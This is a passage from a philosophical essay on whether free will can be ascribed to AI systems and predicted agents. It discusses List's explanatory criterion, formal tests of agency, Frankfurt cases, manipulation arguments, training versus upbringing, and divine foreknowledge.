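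List can reply that infeasibility is only evidence, so new tools would show that we had been wrong about the model. This reply is fair if the evidence is about the three conditions, but the chess computer arguably meets them. It keeps a record of the position, it has moves to choose from, and changing the value it places on its queen would change its play in predictable ways. List excludes it because another explanation is available, not because of what the computer can or can't do. If a chess program were rewritten so badly that no engineer could follow the code, it would get closer to his threshold without gaining any ability.

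Since List already accepts that free will comes in degrees, it would be more consistent to say that the chess computer has a very small amount of what he calls free will. But the thermostat might then have a trace of it too, which he calls over-interpretation.

In the abstract of his 2024 draft, List asked whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as a chooser, whereas in the published abstract he asks for good explanatory reasons to do so. The earlier standard is harder to meet and gives an observer less room to attribute free will just because the intentional stance is convenient.

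### Language-model agents and a critique from 2026

Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, went further than List in 2025. According to Neuroscience News, he drew on Dennett and List to assess two agents built on generative AI, a Minecraft-playing program called Voyager and an imaginary assassin drone, and concluded that generative AI meets all three conditions. The drone example shows only what would follow if something fitted its description. For a real agent like Voyager, someone would have to compare the explanation by choice with rival explanations, including one based on the instructions its designers gave the language model.

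List calls Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own, but does not claim that any current system has free will. He also avoids Martela's term "functional free will" because it could suggest a lesser kind of free will.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique from Sharif University of Technology, argues that List's conditions describe only functional autonomy. A self-driving car has this if it pursues fixed goals flexibly and without supervision. Strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. According to the paper, this takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, because nothing matters to a system without feelings. Moral responsibility is a third level, which also requires sensitivity to norms. The paper places current AI systems at the first level, functional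 autonomy. Its practical concern is that developers will otherwise avoid blame by saying that the system made the decision.

It is reasonable to require that an agent be able to revise its goals, and this resembles Wheeler's requirement that a fully autonomous agent be able to revise its life-plan. Most adults meet the requirement, whereas a checkers program does not. But someone who revises a goal in light of her values isn't revising those values, at least at that moment, so they may be her ultimate goals. If she must be able to revise them too, it is not clear what she would base the revision on.

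The step from revisable goals to consciousness needs more argument. A system might compare its goals with its other commitments and replace those goals without feeling anything. Perhaps such a system wouldn't care about its goals, but then caring is an extra requirement that the ability to revise goals doesn't explain.

The worry about developers is a weaker objection to List because he separates free will from responsibility. Even if an AI system had both, its makers would not be excused, just as an officer is still to blame for an order that a soldier chose to obey. List's third condition also requires beliefs and intentions to be the difference-making causes of actions, which contradicts the critique's description of him as treating higher-level descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal role.

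### Agents and devices

"Clearly superior" would be easier to apply if someone could measure how well each explanation does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to do this. A device, in their terms, is anything we describe by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent is anything we describe by a goal it pursues more or less well. An observer starts with even odds between the two and updates them as the system moves:

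> P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) ÷ [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

Each side of the comparison averages over many hypotheses. In the idealised version, a device that takes ℓ bits to describe gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit halves its weight. This turns the LessWrong commenter's suggestion, which compared the lengths of two descriptions, into a calculation that also penalises wrong predictions.

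Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond to the cell in front of the triangle and its last move. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. The scores below measure how surprising each path was under the two descriptions, so lower is better:

| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
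| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns towards another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A gap of about 7, as in the second row, means odds of roughly 900 to 1 in favour of the agent. The third row shows that an agent needn't be efficient, because no simple reflex would have led the triangle to such an awkward spot. The agent score in the fourth row assumes that the observer allows for agents sometimes changing their minds. Without that assumption, the score rises to 92.1 and the same path looks like the work of a device.

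The method also depends on the observer in a more basic way. A computer program can imitate any agent whose behaviour is computable, and that program counts as a device. Its description is longer than the description of the agent's goal by only a fixed number of bits, however long the observer watches. If computing time is ignored, agents therefore have at most a limited advantage over devices. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time, which lets the advantage grow. The size of the penalty depends on how much computing power the observer can spare, so the formula still needs a number for what is "practically infeasible". They accept this and call the result a subjective probability.

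### Three models of one system

As a simplified example, suppose a system turns left or right at each step, and an observer has three models of it. A crude mechanism treats every turn as a coin toss, so it gives each observed move a probability of 0.5. An agent model, which treats the system as having a goal, gives each observed move a probability of 0.8. A detailed mechanism gives each one 0.95. Compared with the crude mechanism, the agent model takes 10 more bits to state, and the detailed mechanism takes 30 more.

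With priors of 2 to the minus bits, a model that costs c bits and gives each move probability p has a weight of 2^−c × pⁿ after n moves. It is easier to compare total costs in bits, where the lowest total wins:

> total = c + n × log₂(1/p)
>
> crude mechanism: n
>
> agent: 10 + 0.322n
>
> detailed mechanism: 30 + 0.074n

The agent model overtakes the crude mechanism when n exceeds 10 ÷ (1 − 0.322) ≈ 14.7. The detailed mechanism overtakes the agent model when n exceeds 20 ÷ (0.322 − 0.074) ≈ 80.7. So the agent model leads from move 15 to move 80:

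| Moves observed | Crude mechanism | Agent | Detailed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 31.0 |
| 15 | 15.0 | 14.8 | 31.1 |
| 80 | 80.0 | 35.8 | 35.9 |
| 81 | 81.0 | 36.1 | 36.0 |

If being a chooser depended on which model was leading, the system would become a chooser at move 15 and stop being one at move 81, even though it might have worked exactly the same way throughout.

Dennett would presumably deny that anything ends at move 81. With two possible moves, the crude mechanism amounts to listing every turn at one bit each. The agent model has been shorter than that list since move 15, and the gap keeps growing, so the model describes a real pattern. The observer has found a second real pattern, as Brown did. The detailed mechanism saves only about a quarter of a bit per move, so an observer should keep treating the system as an agent if running that mechanism takes more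 work than the saving is worth. Dennett grants that the physical stance ultimately gives better predictions, but he thinks they usually take too much computation to be practical.

List requires the agent model to be clearly ahead, so he would not attribute free will at move 15, when it leads by less than a fifth of a bit. He doesn't say how large the lead must be. If it must be 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1, the agent model is far enough ahead of both rivals only from move 30 to move 40. If it must be 12 bits, the system never qualifies.

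After move 81, he could say that the system turned out to be like the chess computer and that the earlier evidence was misleading. Or he could say that the detailed mechanism predicts better without explaining better, because it doesn't tell us what the system's goal was or what it would have done with a different goal. The second answer fits his account of causal control, and he needs something like it for people, since a detailed enough model of the brain might one day predict their behavior very well. But if he gives that answer, he can't judge explanations by their prediction scores alone.

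### What the system would have done

Scores based on observed moves also can't distinguish a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe from a plug that someone designed, since both block it equally well. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if it knew that its actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock is not an agent under this definition because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

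Their example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. Three times out of four it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of the change and starts going left, then the mouse was going right for the sake of the cheese.

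A thermostat fails this test. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room got cold. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about many AI systems. A program generally won't adapt once its training has finished, while the process that trained it would have. The test could therefore exclude many of the systems Martela accepts, though it isn't obvious whether it excludes language models. A model with fixed internal settings may still change its plan when someone tells it that a door is locked. One can describe this as adapting or as applying an unchanged rule to new information.

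MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to observed behaviour but measure its fit with a particular goal. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues the goal, with whatever level of skill fits best, than by guessing at random. For a mouse that turns towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best such prediction has an average score of

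> 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A random guess scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese and one that always avoids it both get the maximum of 0.69, since neither behaviour is likely to be an accident.

The result depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. If the mouse is looking for water and the model leaves out water, the mouse may seem to have no goal. Any system that follows fixed rules also gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little.

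Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their weaker counter-examples is a mouse in a maze without cheese, where wandering about is as good a way to get cheese as any other. The measure gives zero, which seems right, because nothing the mouse does there could be evidence of whether it wants cheese. Their point about how specifically to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and the same run fits all three. Goals are even harder to identify when other agents are involved. If two mice compete and one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell.

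In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take agency to require a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate inside the boundary, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to inputs. They argue that applying each requirement depends on a prior decision. Someone has to decide whether a person's walking stick is part of the person, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Someone must also decide which goals are meaningful, because a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Abel and colleagues call these decisions a reference frame and describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, though they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide it.

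This makes agency relative to a frame, as speed is, whereas the view that ties agency to ignorance makes it relative to what the observer knows. A passenger who learns how the engine works does not change the train's speed. Likewise, an engineer and a householder should get the same answer about a thermostat from Kenton and colleagues' test if they agree to leave its designers out of the system and agree on what counts as adapting, even though only the engineer could repair it. These tests cover at most the first of List's conditions and part of the third. Passing them doesn't show that a system could have done otherwise.

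## The view that only the agent's own capacities and history count

A man finds a wallet and returns it with the money in it. Whether he did so of his own free will seems to depend on whether he could weigh the reasons for and against keeping it, and perhaps on how he came to be someone who returns wallets. It doesn't seem to matter whether his neighbours expected it, or whether a stronger man could have taken the wallet from him. On the view that only the agent's own capacities and history count, nothing an observer fails to know or do can make a system free, so no way of filling in the schema is correct.

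Philosophers who share this view disagree about what the agent needs. Compatibilists such as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza think it is mainly the ability to recognise reasons and act on them. Source incompatibilists think an action is not free if it traces back wholly to factors beyond the agent, as every action does in a deterministic world.

### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza require an action to come from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the agent's own. The mechanism is whatever process leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. In *Artificial Free Will*, Delarivière illustrates their standard with Matilda, who is dancing and might stop if somebody paid her. The standard does not require that she would stop for €100. But if she would stop for exactly €92.35 and for no other sum, she would not be treating money as a reason in any sane way.

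Under this standard, an agent must recognise a range of reasons in a regular and understandable pattern, but need only sometimes act on them. Someone who knows she should stop smoking but doesn't can therefore still be smoking freely. The agoraphobic man who cannot choose to leave the house fails the standard if nothing would make him leave. If he would leave only to escape a fire, he arguably meets it, which seems too lenient.

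A mechanism also has to belong to the agent. Fischer and Ravizza think people make their mechanisms their own while growing up, as they come to see themselves as agents whom others can fairly praise or blame. An observer might find it hard to tell whether somebody meets these conditions, but that difficulty does not affect whether the person meets them.

### The intervener who never intervenes

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In his first examples, Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts only from fear, we excuse him. But suppose he acts only on his earlier decision, even though he would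 otherwise have given in to the threat. Frankfurt thought we should then hold him responsible, because the threat did not lead him to act.

One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example. Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide against it, he will do whatever it takes to make Jones decide and act as he wants, perhaps by giving him a potion or manipulating his brain directly. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

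Jones could not have avoided doing what Black wanted. Yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because removing Black would not change what Jones did or why. Frankfurt says that what Jones does is not up to him. Frankfurt's conclusion is about responsibility, but many philosophers use "free will" to mean the control that responsibility requires, and in that sense Jones acts freely.

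This is bad news for the view that free will begins where outside control ends. Ashby's law measures a controller by how few outcomes it can leave open, and Black leaves open only one. If his ability to control Jones were decisive, Jones would be unfree, although Black never touches him. The example separates having power over somebody from using it, and only its use seems to take anything away from Jones. (Frankfurt adds that a machine or some natural force could take Black's place, so Black's wicked intentions aren't essential either.)

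The main reply is that Jones still has a small alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes this reply by its usual name, the flicker of freedom. Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he chooses one option and never before he chooses the other. Jones could then at least have shown the sign that would have made Black step in. But an involuntary twitch is a poor alternative, and the possibility of it is hardly why we would blame Jones for what he did.

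Incompatibilists can also ask how reliable the sign is. If it guarantees the decision, they will say that the decision was already determined, so the example assumes what is in dispute. If it does not, Jones might still surprise Black, and then he could have done otherwise. Frankfurt partly answers this in a footnote, where he says that the twitch has to be causally connected with what follows it, but that nothing earlier need have determined the twitch. An incompatibilist may reply that any freedom Jones had must then have come before the twitch.

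*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, a compatibilist's critique of Frankfurt, argues that people who start from the commonsense principle have no good reason to give it up when they hear about Black. The flicker reply also leaves the control view a little room. Someone who accepts the reply can say that Jones stays free only because Black's control is incomplete, so the difference between being free and unfree might depend on something as small as a twitch.

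Even if Frankfurt is right about Black, determinism could still threaten responsibility. Black plays no part in what Jones does, whereas in a deterministic world the remote past helps to produce it. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer used this sort of reason to show how an incompatibilist could accept Frankfurt's lesson. Frankfurt had already noticed that determinism might excuse everybody if people are excused whenever they act as they do *because* they could not have done otherwise. He proposed excusing them if they act *only* because they could not have done otherwise. Somebody who acts because he really wants to may then still be responsible, but the want must play a part in his action.

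### Being the source

Many source incompatibilists accept what Frankfurt says about alternatives and ask instead where an action comes from. McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, states the condition they have in mind roughly as follows:

> The agent contributes something necessary to the action, and nothing independent of the agent was ever sufficient for that contribution.

In a deterministic world, the state of the universe before anyone was born was sufficient for everything people later contribute, so nobody meets the condition.

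Robert Kane thinks that some human choices meet it, though he also requires alternatives. In his best-known example, a businesswoman hurrying to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants to help but also wants to get on in her career. Kane suggests that this conflict stirs up indeterminism in her brain, so nothing settles in advance which effort will succeed. He thinks either choice would still be hers because she would make it for her own reasons. Choices like this gradually form a person's character. Luther could therefore have acted freely even if he was unable to recant, provided that earlier undetermined choices had made him the man he was.

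Derk Pereboom doubts that anyone meets the condition. According to the old objection to chance, if everything about the businesswoman up to the moment of choice leaves both outcomes open, nothing about her seems to settle which one occurs. He allows that an agent who could directly cause a choice, without prior events determining it, would be its source. But he sees no good evidence that such agents exist, so he thinks we probably lack the free will that would make us deserve blame.

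Delarivière rejects the demand for a first cause. A self forms gradually, as people look back at what they have done and revise how they act, and no single choice has to start the process. A friend who knowingly hands an assassin a gun is responsible for doing so, and this does not reduce the assassin's responsibility. If responsibility can lie at several points along a chain of causes, attributing it does not require finding where the chain begins.

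McKenna grants that the source condition may be true, but he thinks incompatibilists can't use it as a premise, because it expresses the intuition that divides them from compatibilists. Incompatibilists need cases in which even compatibilists are inclined to say that somebody who seems to act normally isn't free, and stories about manipulation are supposed to provide such cases.

### Professor Plum and Ernie

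Pereboom tells four stories about a Professor Plum, who kills a woman named White for selfish reasons. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, summarise them:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason about his situation. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and they know that he will decide to kill White as a result. He would not have done so otherwise.
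2. Neuroscientists program Plum in advance to reason in this way, with the same result.
3. Plum grows up in an egoistic society, which instils the same tendencies in him.
4. Plum acquires the tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world, and nobody manipulates him.

In every case, Pereboom supposes that Plum responds to reasons and approves of the desires he acts on, so Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions. Pereboom thinks that Plum clearly isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters to Plum's responsibility, and concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. Since the fourth Plum is like anybody else in a deterministic world, nobody in such a world would be responsible.

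Alfred Mele's zygote argument needs only one comparison. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, and she creates a zygote in a woman named Mary because she has worked out that it will grow into Ernie, who will bring about the event. Ernie then grows up normally. The argument runs:

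1. Ernie does not act freely when he brings about the event.
2. Nothing relevant to freedom distinguishes Ernie from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world do not act freely.

Ernie is harder for compatibilists to deal with than the first Plum, because nobody interferes with him after conception or overrides his judgement by pressing a button.

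### Rejecting the intuition, or finding a difference

Some compatibilists reject the intuition that the manipulated agent isn't responsible. McKenna replies to Pereboom this way, taking his cases in reverse order. An open-minded person hearing about Plum in the fourth case should not be sure that he lacks responsibility, since that is what the two sides are arguing about. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any relevant way, the same uncertainty should carry back to the first. McKenna also points to religious converts and new parents, whose values may change radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, and whom we still hold responsible.

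McKenna is right that the steps work in both directions. But reasoning back to the first case yields only doubt about it, and most people are more confident that the first Plum is a victim than they are of any view about determinism. It isn't obvious why they should give up the more confident judgement. Some philosophers soften the reply by saying that manipulated people are less responsible. Others say that they are fully responsible for what they do but, unlike the rest of us, not for the characters that lead them to do it.

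The other reply is that the cases differ in a relevant way. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that the button in Plum's first case damages his agency as well as his freedom. If so, he never met the compatibilist conditions, and the series fails at its first step.

Another proposal is that manipulation removes responsibility when it bypasses the victim's own capacities. Mele's story of Sweet Sally, one of the kindest people on earth, supports this. A team of psychologists erases her values overnight and implants those of Chuck, a killer who deliberately made himself cruel. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill a neighbour, thinks it over and does it. When they kill, Sally and Chuck may have the same values and respond equally well to reasons. Yet Chuck seems responsible and Sally doesn't, which suggests that history matters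 as well as present capacities.

Bypassing can't explain what is wrong in Ernie's case, because Ernie didn't exist when Diana did her work. De Marco and Cyr describe a case that counts against another possible compatibilist reply, that Diana's intentions make the difference. Natalie was as kind as Sally until a freak electromagnetic storm had the same effect on her, and she seems no more responsible than Sally, though nobody intended anything. The most plausible compatibilist position is probably a mixed one, on which Sally is not responsible because something replaced her values without her having any say, and Ernie is responsible because nothing replaced his. This means accepting that a goddess can plan a free action thirty years ahead, which many people find hard to believe.

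The manipulators in these stories are also excellent predictors, but their foresight doesn't seem to be what makes the victims unfree. Natalie's case involves a storm and no predictor. De Marco and Cyr also discuss versions in which there is a small chance, just before the decision, that the victim will fall unconscious instead of making it. The manipulators can then no longer be sure what will happen, but the victim still seems not to be responsible. Conversely, suppose that Diana found a zygote that had formed in the usual way and merely worked out what it would do in thirty years. She would know as much about that child as about Ernie, but she would have played no part in creating the child, and the story would lose the feature that was meant to trouble us.

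### Training and upbringing

The goals of a trained AI system depend heavily on its developers' choices, so it might seem to be in Plum's position. An engineer who altered a model's internal state during a task to get one particular decision would resemble the neuroscientists with the button. Ordinary training is more like the second or third case, because developers adjust a system's internal settings over many examples until its outputs score well, which leaves it with general tendencies. Developers also lack Diana's foresight, as most parents do when they try to shape a child's character. When OpenAI rewarded a Nerdy style, for example, its models unexpectedly began mentioning goblins.

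Delarivière adopts Dennett's comparison between Deep Blue's designers and Kasparov's parents and teachers. Both groups deserve some credit, but Deep Blue found the winning moves, just as Kasparov found his own in other matches. In *What are the moral implications of intelligent AGI?*, Boden suggests that an AI system with human-level intelligence could learn to be "moral" much as an infant or a dog learns to behave well.

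Developers have more control over how a system turns out than parents have over a child, but the difference is one of degree. Developers can copy a system, try out many versions and discard the ones they dislike. They also choose most of what it learns from, whereas a child inherits a temperament and meets people the parents would never have chosen. However, a strict sect can control nearly everything a child hears, and a company that trains a model on much of the internet has not read most of it.

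Giving reasons is a better candidate for a difference in kind between parenting and training, but parents and developers can both do it. Both can also use reward and repetition, though they combine the two methods in very different proportions. A father who tells his daughter why she mustn't hit her brother invites her to answer back, and one day she may reject what he taught her. Training changes a system's settings whether or not the system has understood or accepted any reason for the change. But parents also rely on reward and repetition long before a toddler can assess reasons, and a developer can explain a rule to a system that can apply the explanation.

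The timing of the influence may matter more. A system's first training has no earlier values to erase, so it resembles Ernie's origin. If a system already had settled values of its own, retraining it to have the opposite ones would be more like what happened to Sweet Sally. This leaves open whether any present system has values in that sense.

For compatibilists, a system's training does not by itself rule out free will. They would ask how the finished system responds to reasons. It also would not matter to them that the developers could retrain the system or shut it down, provided they leave it alone while it decides, as Black left Jones alone. Source incompatibilists would require more. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, but this would not satisfy Kane, because a random draw between two words is not a struggle between two things the model cares about. Pereboom would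 probably say that neither the system nor its developers have free will.

### Thresholds inside the system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for a minimum that any agent must meet. They reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, because it could then no longer be an objective feature of a system. Their proposal sorts systems by how they turn an input I into a response R, leaving aside noise:

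| Class | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: reacts, without memory | R = αI, where α does not depend on the input | A simple thermostat |
| II: has memory, but a fixed way of responding | R = T[I], where T never changes | A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltage |
| III: changes its way of responding | R = T[I], and each response helps to determine the next T | A memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity |

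In simulations, Kagan and colleagues fed all three examples a regularly repeating signal. The thermostat responded instantly. The ordinary memristor's response lagged behind the signal but settled into the same loop every time, while the adaptive memristor's loop kept drifting as its sensitivity changed. Under this proposal, only Class III systems can be agents, but being in Class III is not enough.

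As a necessary condition, this excludes little that anyone would seriously call free, since a single adaptive component meets it. It also depends on observers more than it appears to, because someone has to decide what counts as memory and what counts as the rule. The adaptive memristor adjusts its sensitivity by equations that never change. If we count its sensitivity as part of its memory, the whole device follows a fixed rule, which would put it in Class II. By the same reasoning, a language model with fixed internal settings would be in Class II, however much it seemed to adapt. Kagan and colleagues could answer that the drift is measurable, but measuring it would still leave that decision to be made.

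Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, sets a higher threshold. The system must be a "Kantian whole", which builds and maintains itself out of parts that depend on the whole for their existence, as a living cell does. It must also be able to learn, use a model of itself to predict the results of different actions, and choose among those results according to a goal generated inside it.

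The learning can be very simple. If r is the probability of a response, ρ its reward and a the speed of learning, then after each trial the probability changes on average by

> Δr = a × r × (ρ − average reward).

Suppose a is 0.2 and an animal is equally likely to turn left or right, but only the left turn brings food (a reward of 1 rather than 0). The probability of turning left rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, from 50% to 55%. Computers can already learn like this, so Farnsworth does not think computation is what robots lack. A Mars rover does not qualify because people build it and give it its goals, which makes it an extension of them, like a very sophisticated hammer.

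Farnsworth also measures the depth of free will by counting levels of goals. A bacterium that swims towards glucose has one level, because it can't change the settings that control its search. If it could adjust them according to its own plan, it would have two. A drinker who wants whisky, thinks about the consequences and masters the desire also shows the second level. Farnsworth attributes two levels to most or all vertebrates and does not require consciousness. He admits that the levels have to stop somewhere, and that even in humans natural selection, not the person, supplied the highest goal.

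This admission weakens the case against the rover. If a goal that evolution supplied can count as the organism's own, the fact that engineers supplied the rover's goal can't disqualify the rover. The remaining objection is that the rover doesn't construct itself. But if two robots had the same decision-making program and one also mined the metal for its own arms, that robot would be more independent, yet it is hard to see why only it would choose freely.

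Delarivière's threshold for free will is that others can change an agent's behaviour by holding it responsible, whether through praise and blame or, ideally, by explaining why it should act differently. What the agent is made of doesn't matter. To respond this way, an artificial agent would need to assess its own decisions and let a reason it has grasped affect the rest of what it does. If only a software update could stop an android from murdering people, the android would not meet the threshold.

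Delarivière also warns against what programmers call kludges, tricks that make a system seem more sophisticated than it is. Stock expressions of remorse are an example. By this standard, Gemini's confession that it was a disgrace would count for little unless the self-reproach improved its debugging. A user can often get a language model to change course by explaining what is wrong, which shows at least limited responsiveness. Boden would also ask whether the system has motives that matter to it, which she calls a very big "if".

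Whether holding somebody responsible works also depends on the people who do it. A castaway who shares no language with the islanders around him can't follow their explanations, but he still has free will. Delarivière can say that the castaway has the capacity that matters, because he would respond if they found a way to communicate.

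## Whether a predicted choice can still be free

The five views first disagree about a person whose choices someone else can predict. That person is not free if free will requires unpredictability, but being predicted makes no difference if free will depends only on the agent's own capacities. Theologians argued about this case long before brain scans existed, because they believed God knows in advance everything people will do.

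### Knowing an act and causing it

The sixth-century Roman philosopher Boethius stated the problem in *The Consolation of Philosophy*. He says that if God foresees everything and "can in no wise be deceived" (Standard Ebooks translation), then whatever God foresees must happen. God would also foresee people's plans and purposes, so these could not be free either.

Augustine had offered an answer more than a century earlier, when his friend Evodius asked how God could justly punish sins that He knew would happen. In a passage quoted by the Society of Evangelical Arminians, Augustine replies that if you knew in advance that a man would sin, your knowledge would not force him to. He thought that foreseeing an event no more forces it to happen than remembering it forces it to have happened. Augustine adds that God does not cause everything He foreknows, and that if foreknowledge ruled out punishing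 sinners, it would also rule out rewarding the righteous.

Augustine is right that knowing an act is different from causing it. A woman who knows that her brother will be late does not make him late. But Augustine compares God's foreknowledge to memory, and a memory forms after the person has chosen, whereas foreknowledge exists beforehand. So we can still ask whether the person has the power to do anything else.

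Boethius's solution was to deny that God's knowledge comes before the act. He defined eternity as the "simultaneous and complete possession of infinite life" (*Book V, Prosa 6*, translated on Harvard's Geoffrey Chaucer Website). An eternal being sees all of history at once, and seeing a man walk does not make him walk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) reports two objections. Linda Zagzebski argues that we can do no more about what God timelessly knows than about the past. Peter van Inwagen points out that a timeless God could still put a stone slab in the world today that states what somebody will do in 2034.

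### Being right and being unable to be wrong

The American philosopher Nelson Pike gave the problem its modern form in 1965. Suppose that Jones went to the beach last Saturday, and that God, who exists in time and cannot hold a false belief, believed eighty years ago that he would. According to Pendergraft, in *Nelson Pike's Contribution to the Philosophy of Religion*, Pike thought that Jones went freely only if he was able to do something that would have had one of three results:

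1. God's belief would have been false.
2. God would have held a different belief eighty years ago.
3. God would not have existed.

God's infallibility rules out the first, and the other two would require the past to have been different. So Jones could not have stayed at home, and the same argument applies to everything anyone does.

Pike also considered Augustine's comparison with human foreknowledge. Suppose that Smith, a friend of Jones, correctly believed that Jones would go to the beach. Jones was still able to stay at home, which would have made Smith wrong, but he did not use this ability. If the predictor cannot be wrong, Jones could not have used it, and Pendergraft remarks that an ability nobody can exercise does not seem to be an ability.

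Let B mean that the predictor believed in advance that Jones would go, and A that he goes. The two cases are then:

> Smith: B is true, and A is true.
>
> God: necessarily, if B is true, then A is true.

Pike's argument needs the second. Nobody can now do anything about B, and B guarantees A, so nobody can now do anything about A. The Consequence Argument has the same form, with the remote past and the laws of nature in place of God's belief.

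A perfect record does not make a predictor infallible. A scanner that was right a million times in a row would still be in Smith's position if it could have been wrong. It would be unable to err only if something guaranteed the act, such as deterministic laws combined with complete data. But those laws would guarantee the act even if nobody switched the scanner on. The threat to freedom would then come from determinism, and the scanner would only be evidence of it.

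Many of Pike's critics deny that God's past beliefs are beyond our influence. Some facts that seem to be about the past are partly about the future. For example, in 1900 it was already a fact that Caesar had died 2009 years before the philosopher John Turk Saunders would write a certain paper, but Saunders could have written it a year later. Followers of the medieval philosopher William of Ockham treat God's beliefs about the future the same way. Pike replied that a belief somebody held eighty years ago is entirely in the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that an exception for God's beliefs is ad hoc.

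Others stress that God believes Jones will go *because* Jones will go, and conclude that the belief leaves Jones free to stay at home. Patrick Todd tests this by imagining that God punished you yesterday for something you will do tomorrow. The punishment depends on the act, but it has already happened, so it is hard to believe that you can still refrain from the act.

David Hunt's reply is better suited to human predictors. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that Jones cannot do otherwise, but says Jones may still be free because God's knowledge plays no part in why Jones acts. Frankfurt said the same about Black, but Black had to wait for a sign, which left Jones a flicker of freedom. Foreknowledge involves no waiting, so Hunt thinks it is an even better counter-example to the principle that freedom requires alternatives. He finds the idea in Augustine, whom Pike had called "instructively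 incorrect", and *Augustine on Theological Fatalism* argues that Pike misread him. Anyone who is sure that freedom requires alternatives will not accept Hunt's reply, but they will need a reason other than the fact that someone knew what Jones would do.

### The diner who never orders alcohol

List gives an everyday example of prediction. He prefers not to drink alcohol, so he always orders a non-alcoholic drink at restaurants, and friends who know his preference can predict his order. He still has a choice and could order wine. His friends predict correctly because they understand his reasons, and if he told them he had come to like wine, they would change their prediction.

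If being predictable or understood made people less free, the people we know best would be the least free relative to us, and reliable people would be less free than fickle ones. John Stuart Mill observed in 1843 that people do not feel less free because their close friends are sure how they will act, and that they sometimes resent it when others are unsure. For example, someone who leaves her purse with a friend would insult him by saying she had no idea whether he would steal from it.

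A defender of the criterion can reply that friends predict only the broad outlines. They know the diner won't order wine, but not whether he will have apple juice or mineral water, or what he will say to the waiter. His freedom could lie in these details. But the diner cares about avoiding alcohol and may not care at all which soft drink he gets. If the reply is right, he is free in the part of his order that matters least to him but not in the part he has a reason for. Suppose his friends later notice that he always chooses apple juice when it is cold outside. They can now predict more of the details, but the way he chooses his drink has not changed.

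Mill claimed that if we knew a person's character and motives thoroughly, we could predict their conduct as surely as any physical event. In *What Makes Free Will Free*, Erinakis (2020) argues that entirely new acts are an exception, because people cannot predict what no one can imagine. People who knew everything about the first abstract painter might have predicted what kind of picture the painter intended to make, but not that it would be abstract. Erinakis concludes that a will is substantially free only when it results from this kind of creativity.

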